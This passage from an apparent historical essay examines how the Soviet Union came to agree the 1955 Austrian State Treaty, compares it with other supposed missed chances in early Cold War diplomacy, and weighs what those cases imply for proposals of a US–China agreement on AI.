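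In March 1952 the Western powers made agreement harder by proposing a "short treaty" that left out the concessions on German property they had made in 1949. Moscow rejected it at once. Yet Soviet diplomats approached Austrians in Washington that September, and another contact followed in Bern in November. Stourzh stresses these contacts because many accounts treat Stalin's death as the turning point.

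Julius Raab, who became Austrian chancellor in April 1953, decided that Austria needed Moscow's agreement to gain full independence. He asked Austrians to stop "pinching the tail of the Russian bear". In June, his foreign minister had the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, sound out Moscow about neutrality, but Gehler (2005) reports in *From Non-alignment to Neutrality* that Soviet officials stalled.

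An agreed text was not enough to secure a treaty at the foreign ministers' conference in Berlin early in 1954. NATO (1954) recorded that Molotov introduced new conditions at the outset and held to them even when the West accepted the Soviet wording of all five disputed articles. Above all, he wanted troops of all four powers to stay in Austria until there was a peace treaty with Germany. Dulles told him privately that this was the most unacceptable part of the Soviet proposals. He added that the United States would not try to draw Austria into NATO and would accept neutrality on the Swiss model if the Austrians chose it themselves. Austria promised to join no military alliance. Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian state secretary for foreign affairs, argued that signing would undermine Adenauer's policy and remove the case for a European army, but Molotov still refused.

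### The quarrel in Moscow

In the autumn of 1954, after the French parliament had rejected the European army, the Western powers agreed in Paris to bring West Germany into NATO. Austrian officials expected no Soviet concessions until the parliaments had voted on the agreement. At the end of the year Raab told the Soviet ambassador in Vienna that Austria did not rule out a declaration of neutrality or a withdrawal in stages, but that all foreign troops must leave within a set period. According to Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, Raab predicted to the British ambassador that the Russians would be angry for some weeks and then "might become more negotiable".

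On 8 February 1955 Molotov told the Soviet parliament that he saw no reason for further delay over Austria, provided it joined no military alliance and there were guarantees against another Anschluss, the union with Germany that Hitler had imposed in 1938. Many in the West missed the significance of this statement. *Molotov's Report to the Supreme Soviet of 8th February, 1955* (1955), an analysis written for NATO, interpreted the speech as a move from peaceful coexistence to a "hard" line like that of Stalin's last years.

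Molotov had resisted the policy he was announcing. The fullest account comes from Khrushchev (1955), in *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Concluding Word*, his speech to the party leadership that July. Khrushchev said he had asked Molotov whether he was for war, in which case Vienna was a useful bridgehead, or against it, in which case the troops should leave. Molotov then drafted terms reserving a right to send Soviet troops back if an Anschluss threatened. Khrushchev asked whether he would really start a war over an Anschluss, and the others made Molotov drop the clause.

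Khrushchev was attacking a rival, as Beria's colleagues had been two years earlier, so his account needs support from elsewhere. Stourzh found some in Foreign Ministry papers, which no longer mention the right of re-entry after 24 March 1955. It is less clear that Molotov had been alone in his view. Mueller thinks that most of the leadership shared it until the end of 1954, and that Molotov reacted too slowly when Khrushchev changed course. The diplomat Semyonov claimed in his memoirs that Khrushchev himself had called withdrawal premature in 1954, though no document confirms this.

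Historians also differ over why the Soviet leaders changed their minds. The fear that western Austria would follow West Germany into NATO seems to have mattered most. Semyonov told the Austrian ambassador, in effect, that Moscow wanted to stop the front line through Germany from continuing across Austria. A neutral Austria would also force NATO transports between Munich and Verona to make a long detour. Mueller lists other gains, including a summit with the Western leaders, reconciliation with Yugoslavia and an issue Khrushchev could use against Molotov. According to a document in CVCE (2001), an archive of European history, American officials also gave weight to Soviet fear of the hydrogen bomb.

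### Raab's visit and the price

Moscow invited Raab on 24 March. Eden wanted him warned against going. Llewellyn Thompson, the American high commissioner in Vienna, worried that Raab wanted to be the man who got the Russians out and would concede too much to do it. Thompson had also heard that Raab expected partition if this attempt failed, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Office of the High Commissioner for Austria*. Dulles thought Moscow might be preparing a pretext for partition. These fears were reasonable because Soviet policy was hard to interpret that year.

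The talks began on 12 April. That evening Nikolai Bulganin, the new premier, explained the change in a toast. The American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, reported in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that, according to Bulganin, Moscow had linked Austria to Germany in the hope of making a German settlement easier, but this was no longer possible, so there was no reason to wait.

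Both delegations took minutes, and the two versions largely agree. Raab asked whether the word "neutrality" might cause trouble with the West. Molotov replied that Dulles's statement at Berlin showed it would not. Dulles's statement, which had produced no result in 1954, therefore helped to close the deal fourteen months later.

The Austrians came home with these terms:

- Austria would declare permanent neutrality on the Swiss model, by its own law and outside the treaty.
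- All occupying troops would leave within months. Time's *Mission to Moscow* put them at 45,000 Soviet and 15,000 American soldiers, with fewer than 1,000 each from Britain and France.
- Austria would buy back the former German enterprises for 150 million dollars, pay 2 million for the shipping company and deliver 10 million tons of oil.

These terms were better than the Soviet offer at Berlin, which would have left Moscow with rights to 60 per cent of Austrian oil production, according to Time's *Revolving Defense*.

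The British ambassador in Vienna found the result "to be too good to be true". American policy was to resist neutralisation vigorously, but to give way if the United States would otherwise be alone in blocking a treaty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 245th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows Eisenhower's advisers applying that fallback on 21 April. The Defense Department wanted another week to study the military consequences, but the council gave Dulles authority to proceed. The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Vienna on 15 May. The occupying troops had left by the time the Austrian parliament passed the neutrality law on 26 October, and they did not return.

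### The signs before the agreement

Four signs preceded the 1955 agreement. The table compares them with the situation at Berlin fourteen months earlier, when the same governments failed to agree on much the same treaty.

| Sign | Berlin, February 1954 | Moscow, April 1955 | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concession on the disputed point before talks began | None. Moscow had relaxed controls in its zone but insisted on keeping troops there | Molotov dropped the demand to wait for a German treaty | At once, though some misread it |
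| Private instructions that matched a public offer | They matched the refusal. Officials had warned Molotov that withdrawal would hand Austria to the Americans | Ministry papers gave up the right of re-entry before the Austrians arrived | From the 1990s |
| A leader able to enforce the decision | Nobody was pressing for withdrawal, and most leaders seem to have preferred delay | Khrushchev and his allies overruled Molotov | Only by guesswork |
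| Terms the other side had already said it could accept | Yes | Yes | At once |

Acceptable terms were available in both years, so they were not enough by themselves to produce a treaty. The friendly gestures of 1953 were also a poor guide to Soviet intentions. Moscow upgraded its mission in Vienna to an embassy and eased daily life in the Soviet zone, but it still refused to leave. The informative change was a Soviet concession on the issue that had blocked the treaty. An observer in March 1955 could have noticed it and, like Raab, gone to ask what it meant.

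The list comes from a case whose outcome is known, so hindsight may affect how historians read its evidence. Bulganin's toast would look like a trick if the Red Army were still in Vienna. The re-entry papers are less open to this objection, because officials wrote them for their own leaders before the talks and the finished treaty contained no right of re-entry. Neither side has produced negotiators' papers of this kind for the Stalin Note.

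### What Austria implied for Germany

Some contemporaries concluded that Moscow would give up territory in exchange for neutrality, and that Germany might be next. Soviet propaganda encouraged the idea in early 1955. A French foreign ministry note that Gehler quotes predicted that a neutral Austria would be a constant temptation to West Germans, and Eisenhower thought Germany was the real target. Western governments took the precedent seriously enough to insist that neutrality stay out of the treaty. The withdrawal is the best evidence for this reading, since Moscow gave up oil wells and a military position in central Europe that it could have kept. Moscow also had much more to gain from a neutral Germany than from a neutral Austria, because it would have kept West German soldiers out of NATO.

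The rival inference is that Moscow would make such a trade only for a small country of little value. Mueller attributes the treaty to special circumstances, including Austria's small size and weakness, its position on the edge of both blocs and the relative calm there. In the same period, Moscow also gave up bases in Finland and China that he calls obsolete.

Austria's size probably mattered less than its having no communist government to lose, unlike East Germany. The Austrian communists had proposed dividing the country on the German pattern, but Moscow turned them down in February 1948, most probably because western Austria might have joined West Germany. The Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955) dates one of Khrushchev's attacks on Malenkov over East Germany to 31 January 1955, eight days before Molotov's speech on Austria. Bulganin's toast,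 in which he described Austria as ready for settlement because Germany was not, also fits this explanation.

The Berlin conference of February 1954 also counts against the more hopeful reading. Neutrality was an option then, but it did not change Moscow's position even on Austria. Moscow found neutrality attractive once West Germany's entry into NATO was nearly certain, so historians cannot infer from the prospect of neutrality alone what Moscow would have done about Germany in 1952 or 1953.

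Khrushchev drew a different lesson from the same dates, telling the July meeting that if Moscow had settled with Austria while the Paris agreements were taking shape, the question of the agreements "could have arisen in a different way". Someone in the hall called out that they would never have come about. Khrushchev was accusing Molotov of missing an opportunity. The accusation served his campaign against Molotov, but it is not absurd, since the French National Assembly approved the agreements only narrowly in December 1954. Kreisky had made a similar argument to Molotov at Berlin, before anyone knew the result.

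Historians still dispute whether Khrushchev would have traded East Germany for a neutral united Germany in 1955. Stourzh rejects the idea, while Steininger and Gehler avoid a clear answer. Stourzh also thinks historians of Soviet policy on Germany have paid too little attention to an instruction based on a Presidium decision of 13 May 1955, two days before the signing in Vienna.

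## How the evidence in the five cases compares

The Austrian talks produced an offer, a quarrel in Moscow, two sets of minutes and a treaty that held. The evidence in the other four cases is much thinner. For 1944 there is no evidence from Moscow, because nobody approached Stalin, but the American papers show that some insiders thought an approach reasonable. Vannevar Bush recorded in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he had told the secretary of war, Stimson, that an international control agreement "most certainly ought to be explored", and Stimson agreed completely.

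| | Bohr's proposal, 1944 | Stimson's proposal, 1945 | Stalin Note, 1952 | Stalin's heirs, 1953 | Austria, 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have had to act differently | Roosevelt and Churchill | Truman and Byrnes | Adenauer, for a meeting. The three Western governments, and probably Stalin, for a settlement | Eisenhower and Dulles, for a summit. Adenauer and the Soviet leaders too, for a settlement | Nobody |
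| Sign that the other side was willing | None | Moscow's quick consent to a UN commission in December | The second note, which gave ground on elections | *Pravda*'s mild replies to Eisenhower and Churchill | Molotov's speech of February, which dropped the demand to wait for a German treaty |
| Best document for a real chance | Bush's record that Stimson wanted control explored | Stalin's approval of permanent inspection, November 1946 | Soviet drafts whose terms grew more generous | Malenkov's prepared speech accepting a capitalist united Germany | Ministry papers that gave up the right of re-entry |
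| Best document against | The Hyde Park aide-mémoire | Stalin's decree of 20 August on the bomb | Minutes of Stalin's talk with the East Germans on 7 April | Molotov's draft instructions of January 1954 | Molotov's earlier draft, which kept the right of re-entry |
| Was it partly tested? | No | Yes, in Moscow and at the UN, on other terms | Only by an exchange of notes | Yes, at Berlin in 1954, after Beria's fall | Yes, fully |
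| Strong claim | Very doubtful | Improbable but not refuted | Very doubtful | Doubtful for Germany, with almost no evidence for the arms race | Agreement followed and lasted |
| Weak claim | Survives for a general private statement | Survives for a private conversation | Survives for a meeting about elections | Survives for an ambassador's question | Raab's visit was the probe, and it worked |

In each failed case the strong claim is at best doubtful, but some modest version of the weak claim survives. That may be because the weak claim is easy to satisfy, so it needs a stricter test.

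Historians have also used the Austrian case to judge the German one. Ruggenthaler credits Günter Bischof with arguing in 1991 that Moscow could not have meant its offer of neutrality to Germany while it refused to move on Austria. Ruggenthaler later found that Vyshinsky had told Stalin they must not draw attention away from the German question, and his article *Wielki blef Stalina* (2009) concludes that Moscow was not ready for neutrality even in Austria during the exchange of notes. Steininger objects that the West's short treaty of March 1952 demanded an unconditional withdrawal and did not mention neutrality, so Moscow had no reason to take up Austria as well. He is right about that treaty, but Moscow could have made its own offer on Austria, as it did three years later, and its failure to do so in 1952 is modest evidence against Stalin's sincerity.

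### What each kind of evidence can show

Historians of these cases rely on five kinds of evidence, ranked here from best to worst as a guide to what a government would have accepted.

1. Acts that were costly to reverse show what a government would pay. Moscow gave up oil wells and a military position in central Europe when it left Austria.
2. Internal instructions and drafts show what leaders wanted their own officials to do. Molotov's draft instructions for the Berlin conference of 1954 put stopping West German rearmament first and a German peace treaty last.
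3. Records of talks with allies show what a leader wanted a dependent government to believe, which may also be what the leader thought. Stalin told the East Germans on 7 April 1952 that compromise was hopeless, two days before Moscow gave ground on elections.
4. Public offers fix the terms and the date but not the motive. Loth and Wettig have drawn opposite conclusions from the text of the Stalin Note.
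5. Later memoirs may contain the only testimony about a motive, but the witness has had years to rearrange it. Semyonov's story that Stalin wanted a guarantee of Western refusal reached print more than forty years later, through another man.

The order of the last two, public offers and memoirs, is debatable, since memoirs at least address motive. But readers can test a public offer by imagining that it was accepted and asking what would have followed.

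How much an internal paper proves depends on the evidence about who supported it. Ruggenthaler criticizes Loth for inferring Stalin's wishes from Foreign Ministry drafts, since the ministry's departments had to produce proposals whether or not Stalin agreed with them. Filitov doubts that Stalin did much more than delay the note, and thinks Molotov was the decisive figure. Ruggenthaler (2012), in *Neutrality for Germany or Stabilizing the Eastern Bloc?*, replies that the Politburo decided nothing on Germany without Stalin's approval, even when he was away from Moscow for long periods.

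The April talks took place after the Western reply, so they may reflect Stalin's disappointment. An internal paper from 18 February 1951, more than a year before the note, avoids this problem. In it, Vyshinsky advised Molotov to use the West German movement for neutrality because it made rearmament harder, and concluded that Washington, London and Paris would oppose neutrality in any event. Ruggenthaler finds no hope of a neutral, united Germany in that month's papers. Stalin could have changed his mind over the following year, but a historian who claims he did needs a document showing the change.

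By contrast, an internal assessment of the note's effects is very little help in judging whether the offer was sincere. In *On The Western Powers' Policy Regarding the German Question*, a top-secret report written after the Western notes of 23 September 1952, Turginov credited the Soviet proposal with causing "serious difficulties" for American policy. An official would write that whether the proposal was propaganda or a real offer.

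Contemporary records sometimes allow historians to check memoirs. Loth placed the meeting in Semyonov's story in August 1951, when Semyonov was in Moscow. But according to Ruggenthaler, Stalin's visitors' book for that year shows only one meeting between the two men, on 28 February. The Politburo kept no minutes, so the conversation could have happened at that meeting, in 1952, or not at all. Steininger points out that Ruggenthaler quotes this story despite rejecting Soviet politicians' recollections elsewhere.

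### Whose files historians could read

Historians could read Western files long before Soviet ones. Sherwin worked from American papers in the early 1970s, two decades before comparable Soviet documents became available. British files on the Stalin Note opened in 1983. In *Die Stalin-Note*, Wettig (2015) recalls being the first historian to use the Moscow files on the note, in 1992. Molotov's papers, which Ruggenthaler used, did not open to historians generally until 2004.

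Holloway notes in *Sources for Stalin and the Bomb* that an extensive Western literature on Soviet nuclear policy appeared during the Cold War. In an interview with the Nuclear Museum, he says he at first had to work with official statements, opaque military writing and information from the American government. He compares himself to a drunk man looking for a lost wallet under the lamppost. Even historians in Moscow depended on Western sources. In *The Making of a Russian Cold War Historian*, Zubok (2021) recalls learning about Soviet foreign policy from published American documents. When he gained access to Foreign Ministry papers in 1988, he had to write his notes in a classified notebook that a KGB representative kept in a safe.

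This difference tended to make the West look responsible. A historian who reads cabinet minutes finds options that leaders discussed and dropped, and each can look like a missed chance. Zaidi and Dafoe describe seven proposals for the international control of atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, of which only Gromyko's was Soviet. In such a list, Western leaders appear to choose among alternatives while Moscow answers once. Soviet officials may have had fewer options, or historians may have fewer of their papers. Sherwin and Steininger both blamed Western governments after working mainly in Western files. But using Western files did not always lead historians to blame the West. Graml used American documents in 1981 and called the missed opportunity of 1952 a legend.

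Opening the Soviet archives did not by itself balance the evidence. Zubok found the first Soviet files he read reductionist and wrong, and Western historians persuaded him that Soviet policy had been hostile without good reason. Reviewers who knew the American archives better than he did then told him that most Soviet intelligence estimates had been accurate, and that American policy around the Soviet borders had been as aggressive as Soviet analysts feared. He now complains that young historians are neglecting the plentiful Soviet records and returning to British and American ones.

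The Soviet record also remains selective. The Foreign Ministry chooses which files to bring researchers, who cannot consult the catalogue. When Ruggenthaler wrote, about 200 of Stalin's folders, including key documents, were still closed. The archive's copy of the Politburo's most secret decisions leaves out those that remain classified. Wettig notes that he and later historians often received different documents, but thinks that together these give an almost complete picture of the note. The Russian historian Volkov concluded that historians would never discover Stalin's motives because the documents do not exist. Volkov had seen only the records of Stalin's talks with the East Germans and one of Molotov's files, so Wettig's view is better founded, though it applies more to the drafting of the note than to what Stalin would have accepted.

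### What an untested offer leaves out

Even a fully open archive would not show how a negotiation that never happened would have gone. As Lebow notes in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* (1999), an attempt at accommodation can fail over sincerity, terms, or support from allies or at home. An untested offer provides some evidence about sincerity, a little about support, and almost none about terms.

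The Austrian case shows that opening positions can mislead. A historian whose evidence ended with Molotov's refusal at Berlin in February 1954 would have concluded, with good documents, that Moscow would not leave Austria, yet it agreed to do so fourteen months later. Most of the Soviet evidence on the 1952 note records positions taken before any bargaining, so a hard line in it doesn't prove that Moscow would have kept to that line.

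The missing record can also make an offer look better than it was. No conference on Germany took place in 1952, so nobody can point to the clause over which it would have collapsed. People who imagine a successful conference seldom consider that it could have failed as the Berlin talks on Austria did in 1954, when the ministers reached no settlement even after the West had accepted Moscow's wording.

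Even when governments did talk, the result can hide changes in their positions. During the United Nations talks of 1946, the Soviet delegation moved slightly in November by adding inspection to its proposals, as the cables published by the Wilson Center show. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* nevertheless says that neither side "budged an inch".

### Who has to prove what

If an offer was never tested, nobody can prove whether it would have succeeded, so the argument depends on whether the critic or the decision-maker has the burden of proof.

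A critic who makes the strong claim, that an agreement was more likely than not, should have to show that the chance existed, because an unanswered offer gives no reason to start from such a high probability. But a historian who says that there was no chance at all also has to produce evidence. The lack of proof that Stalin was sincere is a good reply to the strong claim about 1952, but it does not establish that he was bluffing.

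For the weak claim, the decision-maker should carry more of the burden of proof. Only governments could ask the question, and because they didn't, nobody else can know the answer, so it would be unfair to let them use the lack of evidence as a defence. But leaders turn down far more ideas than they could ever justify refusing, so the critic should first have to show that someone was offering this one.

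Levy sets out several views of which options count. Niall Ferguson would include only options that the evidence shows contemporaries considered. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen also require that the option lost narrowly. Paul Schroeder would add options that leaders failed to see or take seriously. Acheson's plan for a four-power meeting in 1952 meets the strictest of these standards because it came close to happening. Bohr's proposal for a private talk with Stalin may meet only Schroeder's, since Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a public announcement, which Bohr had not suggested, rather than the private talk.

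After that, the decision-maker must give a reason that was good at the time. Adenauer had one in 1952, because he feared that long talks would wreck the treaties before his cabinet let him sign them. Even a historian who thinks he weighed the risk badly can accept that he met this burden. Byrnes's reason for waiting in 1945 was weaker, because the bomb did not help him in London as he expected, though he could not have known that on 12 September. Stimson would have put the burden on those who distrusted Moscow. He told Truman that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", but this maxim about people in general is not evidence about Stalin.

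Whether a decision was reasonable is a separate question from whether it missed an opportunity. Levy notes that lawyers ask what a reasonable person would have done, which depends on what that person could have known. To judge whether an opportunity existed, historians can use everything they have learned since. Adenauer's advice could therefore have been reasonable even if Stalin was sincere, and Roosevelt's silence could have been foolish even if Stalin would have built the bomb regardless. Levy quotes Hillary Clinton saying in 2006 that she would have voted against authorising the Iraq war "if we knew then what we know now". Someone who says this admits to having been wrong about the facts, but not to having voted carelessly.

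Leaders do not know everything in their government's files, so historians need to take care in establishing what they knew. The aide-mémoire that Roosevelt and Churchill initialled in September 1944 committed the United States on post-war atomic policy. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy before the Potsdam conference. In 1952 Moscow had the advantage, because its agents could read French diplomatic telegrams.

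### What a probe was worth

A leader who did not know the answer could still ask whether finding out was worth the cost. Let the cost of a probe be 1, and let B be the benefit of success, measured in the same units. With the invented 9 per cent chance from the summit of 1953, the probe is worth making if

0.09 × B > 1, which means B > 11.1.

The benefit of success has to be more than about eleven times the cost of the probe. If the cost is 1, a success worth 20 gives an expected gain of 1.8, which justifies the probe, but a success worth 10 gives only 0.9, which does not.

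Small changes in the assumptions move this threshold a good deal.

| Assumption | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 9 per cent chance of success | 11.1 times the cost |
| 4 per cent chance | 25 times |
| 18 per cent chance | 5.6 times |
| 9 per cent chance, and a refusal is itself worth half the cost | 6.1 times |
| 9 per cent chance, and a 1 in 20 risk of losing something worth ten times the cost | 16.7 times |

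A refusal can be useful because it settles a doubt. That was part of Acheson's reasoning in 1952. According to Steininger, he did not want Western plans delayed by mere speculation that Moscow might make major concessions for German unity, and a meeting could have ended the speculation.

Asking in stages also reduces the expected effort. Suppose a private question takes 1 unit of effort, full negotiations take 4 more, and there is an even chance that Moscow will not bargain. Asking first then takes an expected 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 units, while committing to the whole process at the start takes 5. A conversation between Harriman and Stalin in October 1945, or an ambassador's question to Molotov in May 1953, is therefore easier to defend than a summit.

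The calculation has a serious weakness. If success means preventing the nuclear arms race, its value is so large that almost any approach passes, however unlikely to succeed. The quality of a probe then depends on what a government gives up by making it and whether the answer would be informative. Byrnes learned little in December 1945 because he asked for a commission, which Stalin could accept whatever he intended to do about the bomb. It is more useful to ask for something that an insincere government would probably refuse, such as an agreement on who would supervise elections in East Germany.

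It is also easy to leave out costs that are hard to price:

- Allied mistrust. Roosevelt had promised Churchill not to share information about the bomb without his consent, and Churchill's call for a summit in 1953 alarmed Adenauer.
- Delay. Talks about Germany in 1952 could have held up the treaties on the European army for months, even if Moscow never made a concession.
- Trouble at home. Republicans attacked the very modest agreement of December 1945 as a giveaway, which made a larger offer harder.
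- Lost leverage. An offer can look like weakness, and Stalin himself feared that seeming weak would invite more pressure.
- Harm to people outside the talks. Rumours of reunification raised hopes in East Germany in June 1953, shortly before Soviet troops put down the rising.

Not asking also had drawbacks, which have to be weighed against those of asking. For example, Stalin's allies gave him a reason to distrust them by keeping silent about the bomb.

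## AI arguments that rest on an earlier approach to a rival

The atomic diplomacy of the 1940s also comes up in the current dispute over whether the United States should seek an agreement with China on artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers believe that an early offer to the Soviet Union could have prevented the nuclear arms race, and conclude that the United States should make one to China. Others take the failure of the 1940s as a reason not to try. Both conclusions depend on what Stalin would have done, so both need the same kind of evidence that historians need to judge Bohr's and Stimson's proposals.

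### How writers on AI use the 1940s

*Cold War to Code War* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, states the counterfactual most plainly. It lists occasions when nuclear war came close and says "there was an alternative to these close calls", meaning the Baruch Plan of 1946. A blog post, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), tells the plan's history in terms that could also describe an AI pause. Rufo Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants a treaty between the United States and China inspired by the plan. His coalition is trying to reach about a dozen people who could persuade President Donald Trump to take the lead.

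Other writers use different moments from the early nuclear age. Jogalekar's *What Would an AI Treaty Between Countries Look Like?* cites Bohr's warning against seeking security through secrecy and points out that nine states went on to acquire nuclear weapons. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay on Henry Kissinger's website, starts from Stimson's proposal of September 1945. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, uses the four years when only America had the bomb. It argues that the bomb brought the country unequalled influence, but that the race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before.

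Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. An early approach to Moscow was possible.
2. It would have changed Soviet conduct enough to prevent or slow the arms race.
3. AI today is at a similar stage.
4. An approach to Beijing is therefore worth making now.

The conclusion is only that someone should ask, while the statement about Soviet conduct is a strong claim with poor evidence behind it. The case for Washington merely asking Beijing a question doesn't depend on that claim, because asking takes little effort and can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely. A proposal that the United States stop work first, in the hope that China will follow, does need something like it, because stopping alone would put the United States at a disadvantage if Beijing did not respond.

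The choice of date also matters. Washington did propose the Baruch Plan, and Moscow did not accept it, so the plan could have prevented the arms race only if its terms had been different or Stalin had been more willing to accept them. The plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until international control was working, although ControlAI describes it as complete American nuclear disarmament.

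The essay on Kissinger's website also makes the history neater than it was. In its account, Stimson proposed sharing the atomic monopoly with Stalin and Churchill, and Truman set up a committee under Acheson to pursue the idea. In fact, Stimson proposed to stop making bombs and impound the existing ones, and Churchill had already lost office. Byrnes, not Truman, authorised Acheson's committee, in January 1946, after Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission. These errors are small, but they make it seem that Washington worked steadily on Stimson's idea, when it had mostly dropped it.

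### Zaidi and Dafoe on why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe went through the years from 1944 to 1951 looking for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They found some encouragement, since governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. But they judge that the failure of international control was overdetermined, and they name these causes:

- **Stages.** Any step-by-step plan helped one side first. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained in 1946 that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.
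- **Inspection.** Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.
- **American reluctance.** Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army and expected to stay ahead for years. General Groves compared the two countries' industries to "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".
- **Soviet reluctance.** Stalin was committed to his own bomb from August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors.
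- **Mistrust.** Quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran made each government more suspicious of the other.
- **Confusion.** Leaders muddled through, and a signed agreement might soon have broken down.

Better-informed and more open policymaking would therefore probably not have produced an agreement in 1945 or 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think this would have taken very different circumstances, and they list five "distant counterfactuals":

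- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945.
- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders are far more farsighted, or far more afraid of an arms race.
- The United States destroys the Soviet programme in a preventive strike or forces Moscow to stop it.

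These counterfactuals depart from actual history by different amounts. Under the minimal-rewrite rule, Stalin's death in 1945 is a small change because it alters one event. Its result is uncertain, though, and his actual successors went ahead with a thermonuclear bomb in 1953. Equal strength in 1945 would mean rewriting years of industrial and military history. The preventive strike would have stopped a rival's programme without any agreement, so it doesn't belong in an argument about diplomacy.

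Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock to the way leaders made decisions could have changed the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that several causes were each enough to produce failure, unless the shock needed to be as large as the changes on their list. They sensibly advise readers to study how leaders behaved and to give less weight to the outcome.

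Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that they concentrated on the American side because historians had written relatively little about the Soviet one. Their judgment of Stalin draws on specialists such as Holloway, Craig and Radchenko, but they also quote what Gromyko recalled four decades later.

### The pessimistic lesson is also a counterfactual

The claim that nothing would have worked needs evidence too. Zaidi and Dafoe supply some for the years they discuss, but they also write that the obstacles were connected, and that the structural ones tended to cause the confusion and the lack of support. If so, removing one obstacle might have weakened others, whereas overdetermination requires several causes that were each sufficient alone. The best candidate for such a cause is Stalin's refusal of real inspection. The Soviet documents support it fairly well, though they are better evidence that a deal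 was improbable than that it was impossible. The verdict is also about 1945 and 1946, so it doesn't settle what a private talk in 1944 would have done. Nor does it settle whether the powers could have agreed to a fixed number of bombs each.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), which opposes AI diplomacy, argues that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. It says American courts would make American firms obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms did not. It compares this cheating to German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control.

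The 1946 talks lend this some support. Gromyko's plan would have banned atomic weapons and left each state to punish offenders under its own laws, which is close to what NIPP fears. But the sensible response to such a plan is to demand inspection and see what the other side says. Although the fear of cheating is a good reason not to sign an agreement that nobody can check, it is a poor reason not to ask Beijing which checks it would accept.

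NIPP also thinks China wants an agreement because it is behind in developing AI. In 1945 being behind gave the Soviet Union a reason to oppose a freeze, which would have left it without the weapon America had. Chinese attitudes may be closer to the Soviet one. According to the article *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, finds Chinese strategists generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. Zhao and NIPP can both be right only if the effect of being behind depends on the terms of the agreement. A country that is behind might welcome a slowdown that binds only the leader but reject a freeze that binds both.

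### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorted them into four groups, on the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics often say that the two technologies differ too much for the comparison to help. Hatz answers that its most useful functions don't require them to be alike:

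- It supplies concepts. Some researchers have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening the infrastructure that AI needs.
- It supplies cautionary examples. One team concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.
- It widens the range of proposals that people take seriously, because officials once seriously considered giving an international body control of the world's uranium.

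None of these functions is prediction. A negotiator can learn from the Baruch Plan to avoid a one-sided sequence of steps, but cannot use it to estimate the probability that Beijing would accept a fairer one. Writers who use 1945 to argue about 2026 usually want that estimate, and Hatz's review gives them little help in making it.

Some work in the review challenges the idea that earlier is better. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, contrast the Baruch Plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear states. Zaidi and Dafoe's item about equal strength supports the same view. If they are right, an approach made while one side is well ahead is badly timed, and a bargain becomes easier as the rival catches up. But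 in a model by Stafford and colleagues, also in the review, races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. A deal may therefore be easiest to reach when an accident is most likely, which is a reason to start talking before then without expecting quick results.

### Whether AI is at a similar stage

AI in 2026 does not match any of the historical moments that writers compare it to. Bohr wanted to tell Stalin about something secret, but Beijing already knows that American companies are building powerful AI. Stimson made his proposal after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe note that enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds little strategic value once a country can strike back after an attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. This would make it harder to design a deal that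 lets each side have "enough".

Private companies also play a larger role in AI than they did in the bomb programmes. In the 1940s governments owned and paid for those programmes, so Truman could have ordered a halt. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private firms to push AI forward whatever governments do. The Center for American Progress, a think-tank, describes fierce competition between laboratories as well as competition between their countries. It thinks important groups may not take up the idea of slowing AI development until one of the two governments makes it a priority. An American president who wanted an agreement to succeed at home would therefore have to bind companies as well as persuade Congress.

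On the other hand, private and academic research gives the United States and China contacts that Bohr could only hope for. He had one letter from Kapitza, which he suspected was a lure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants Washington to draw on its companies' expertise in talks with Beijing, while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

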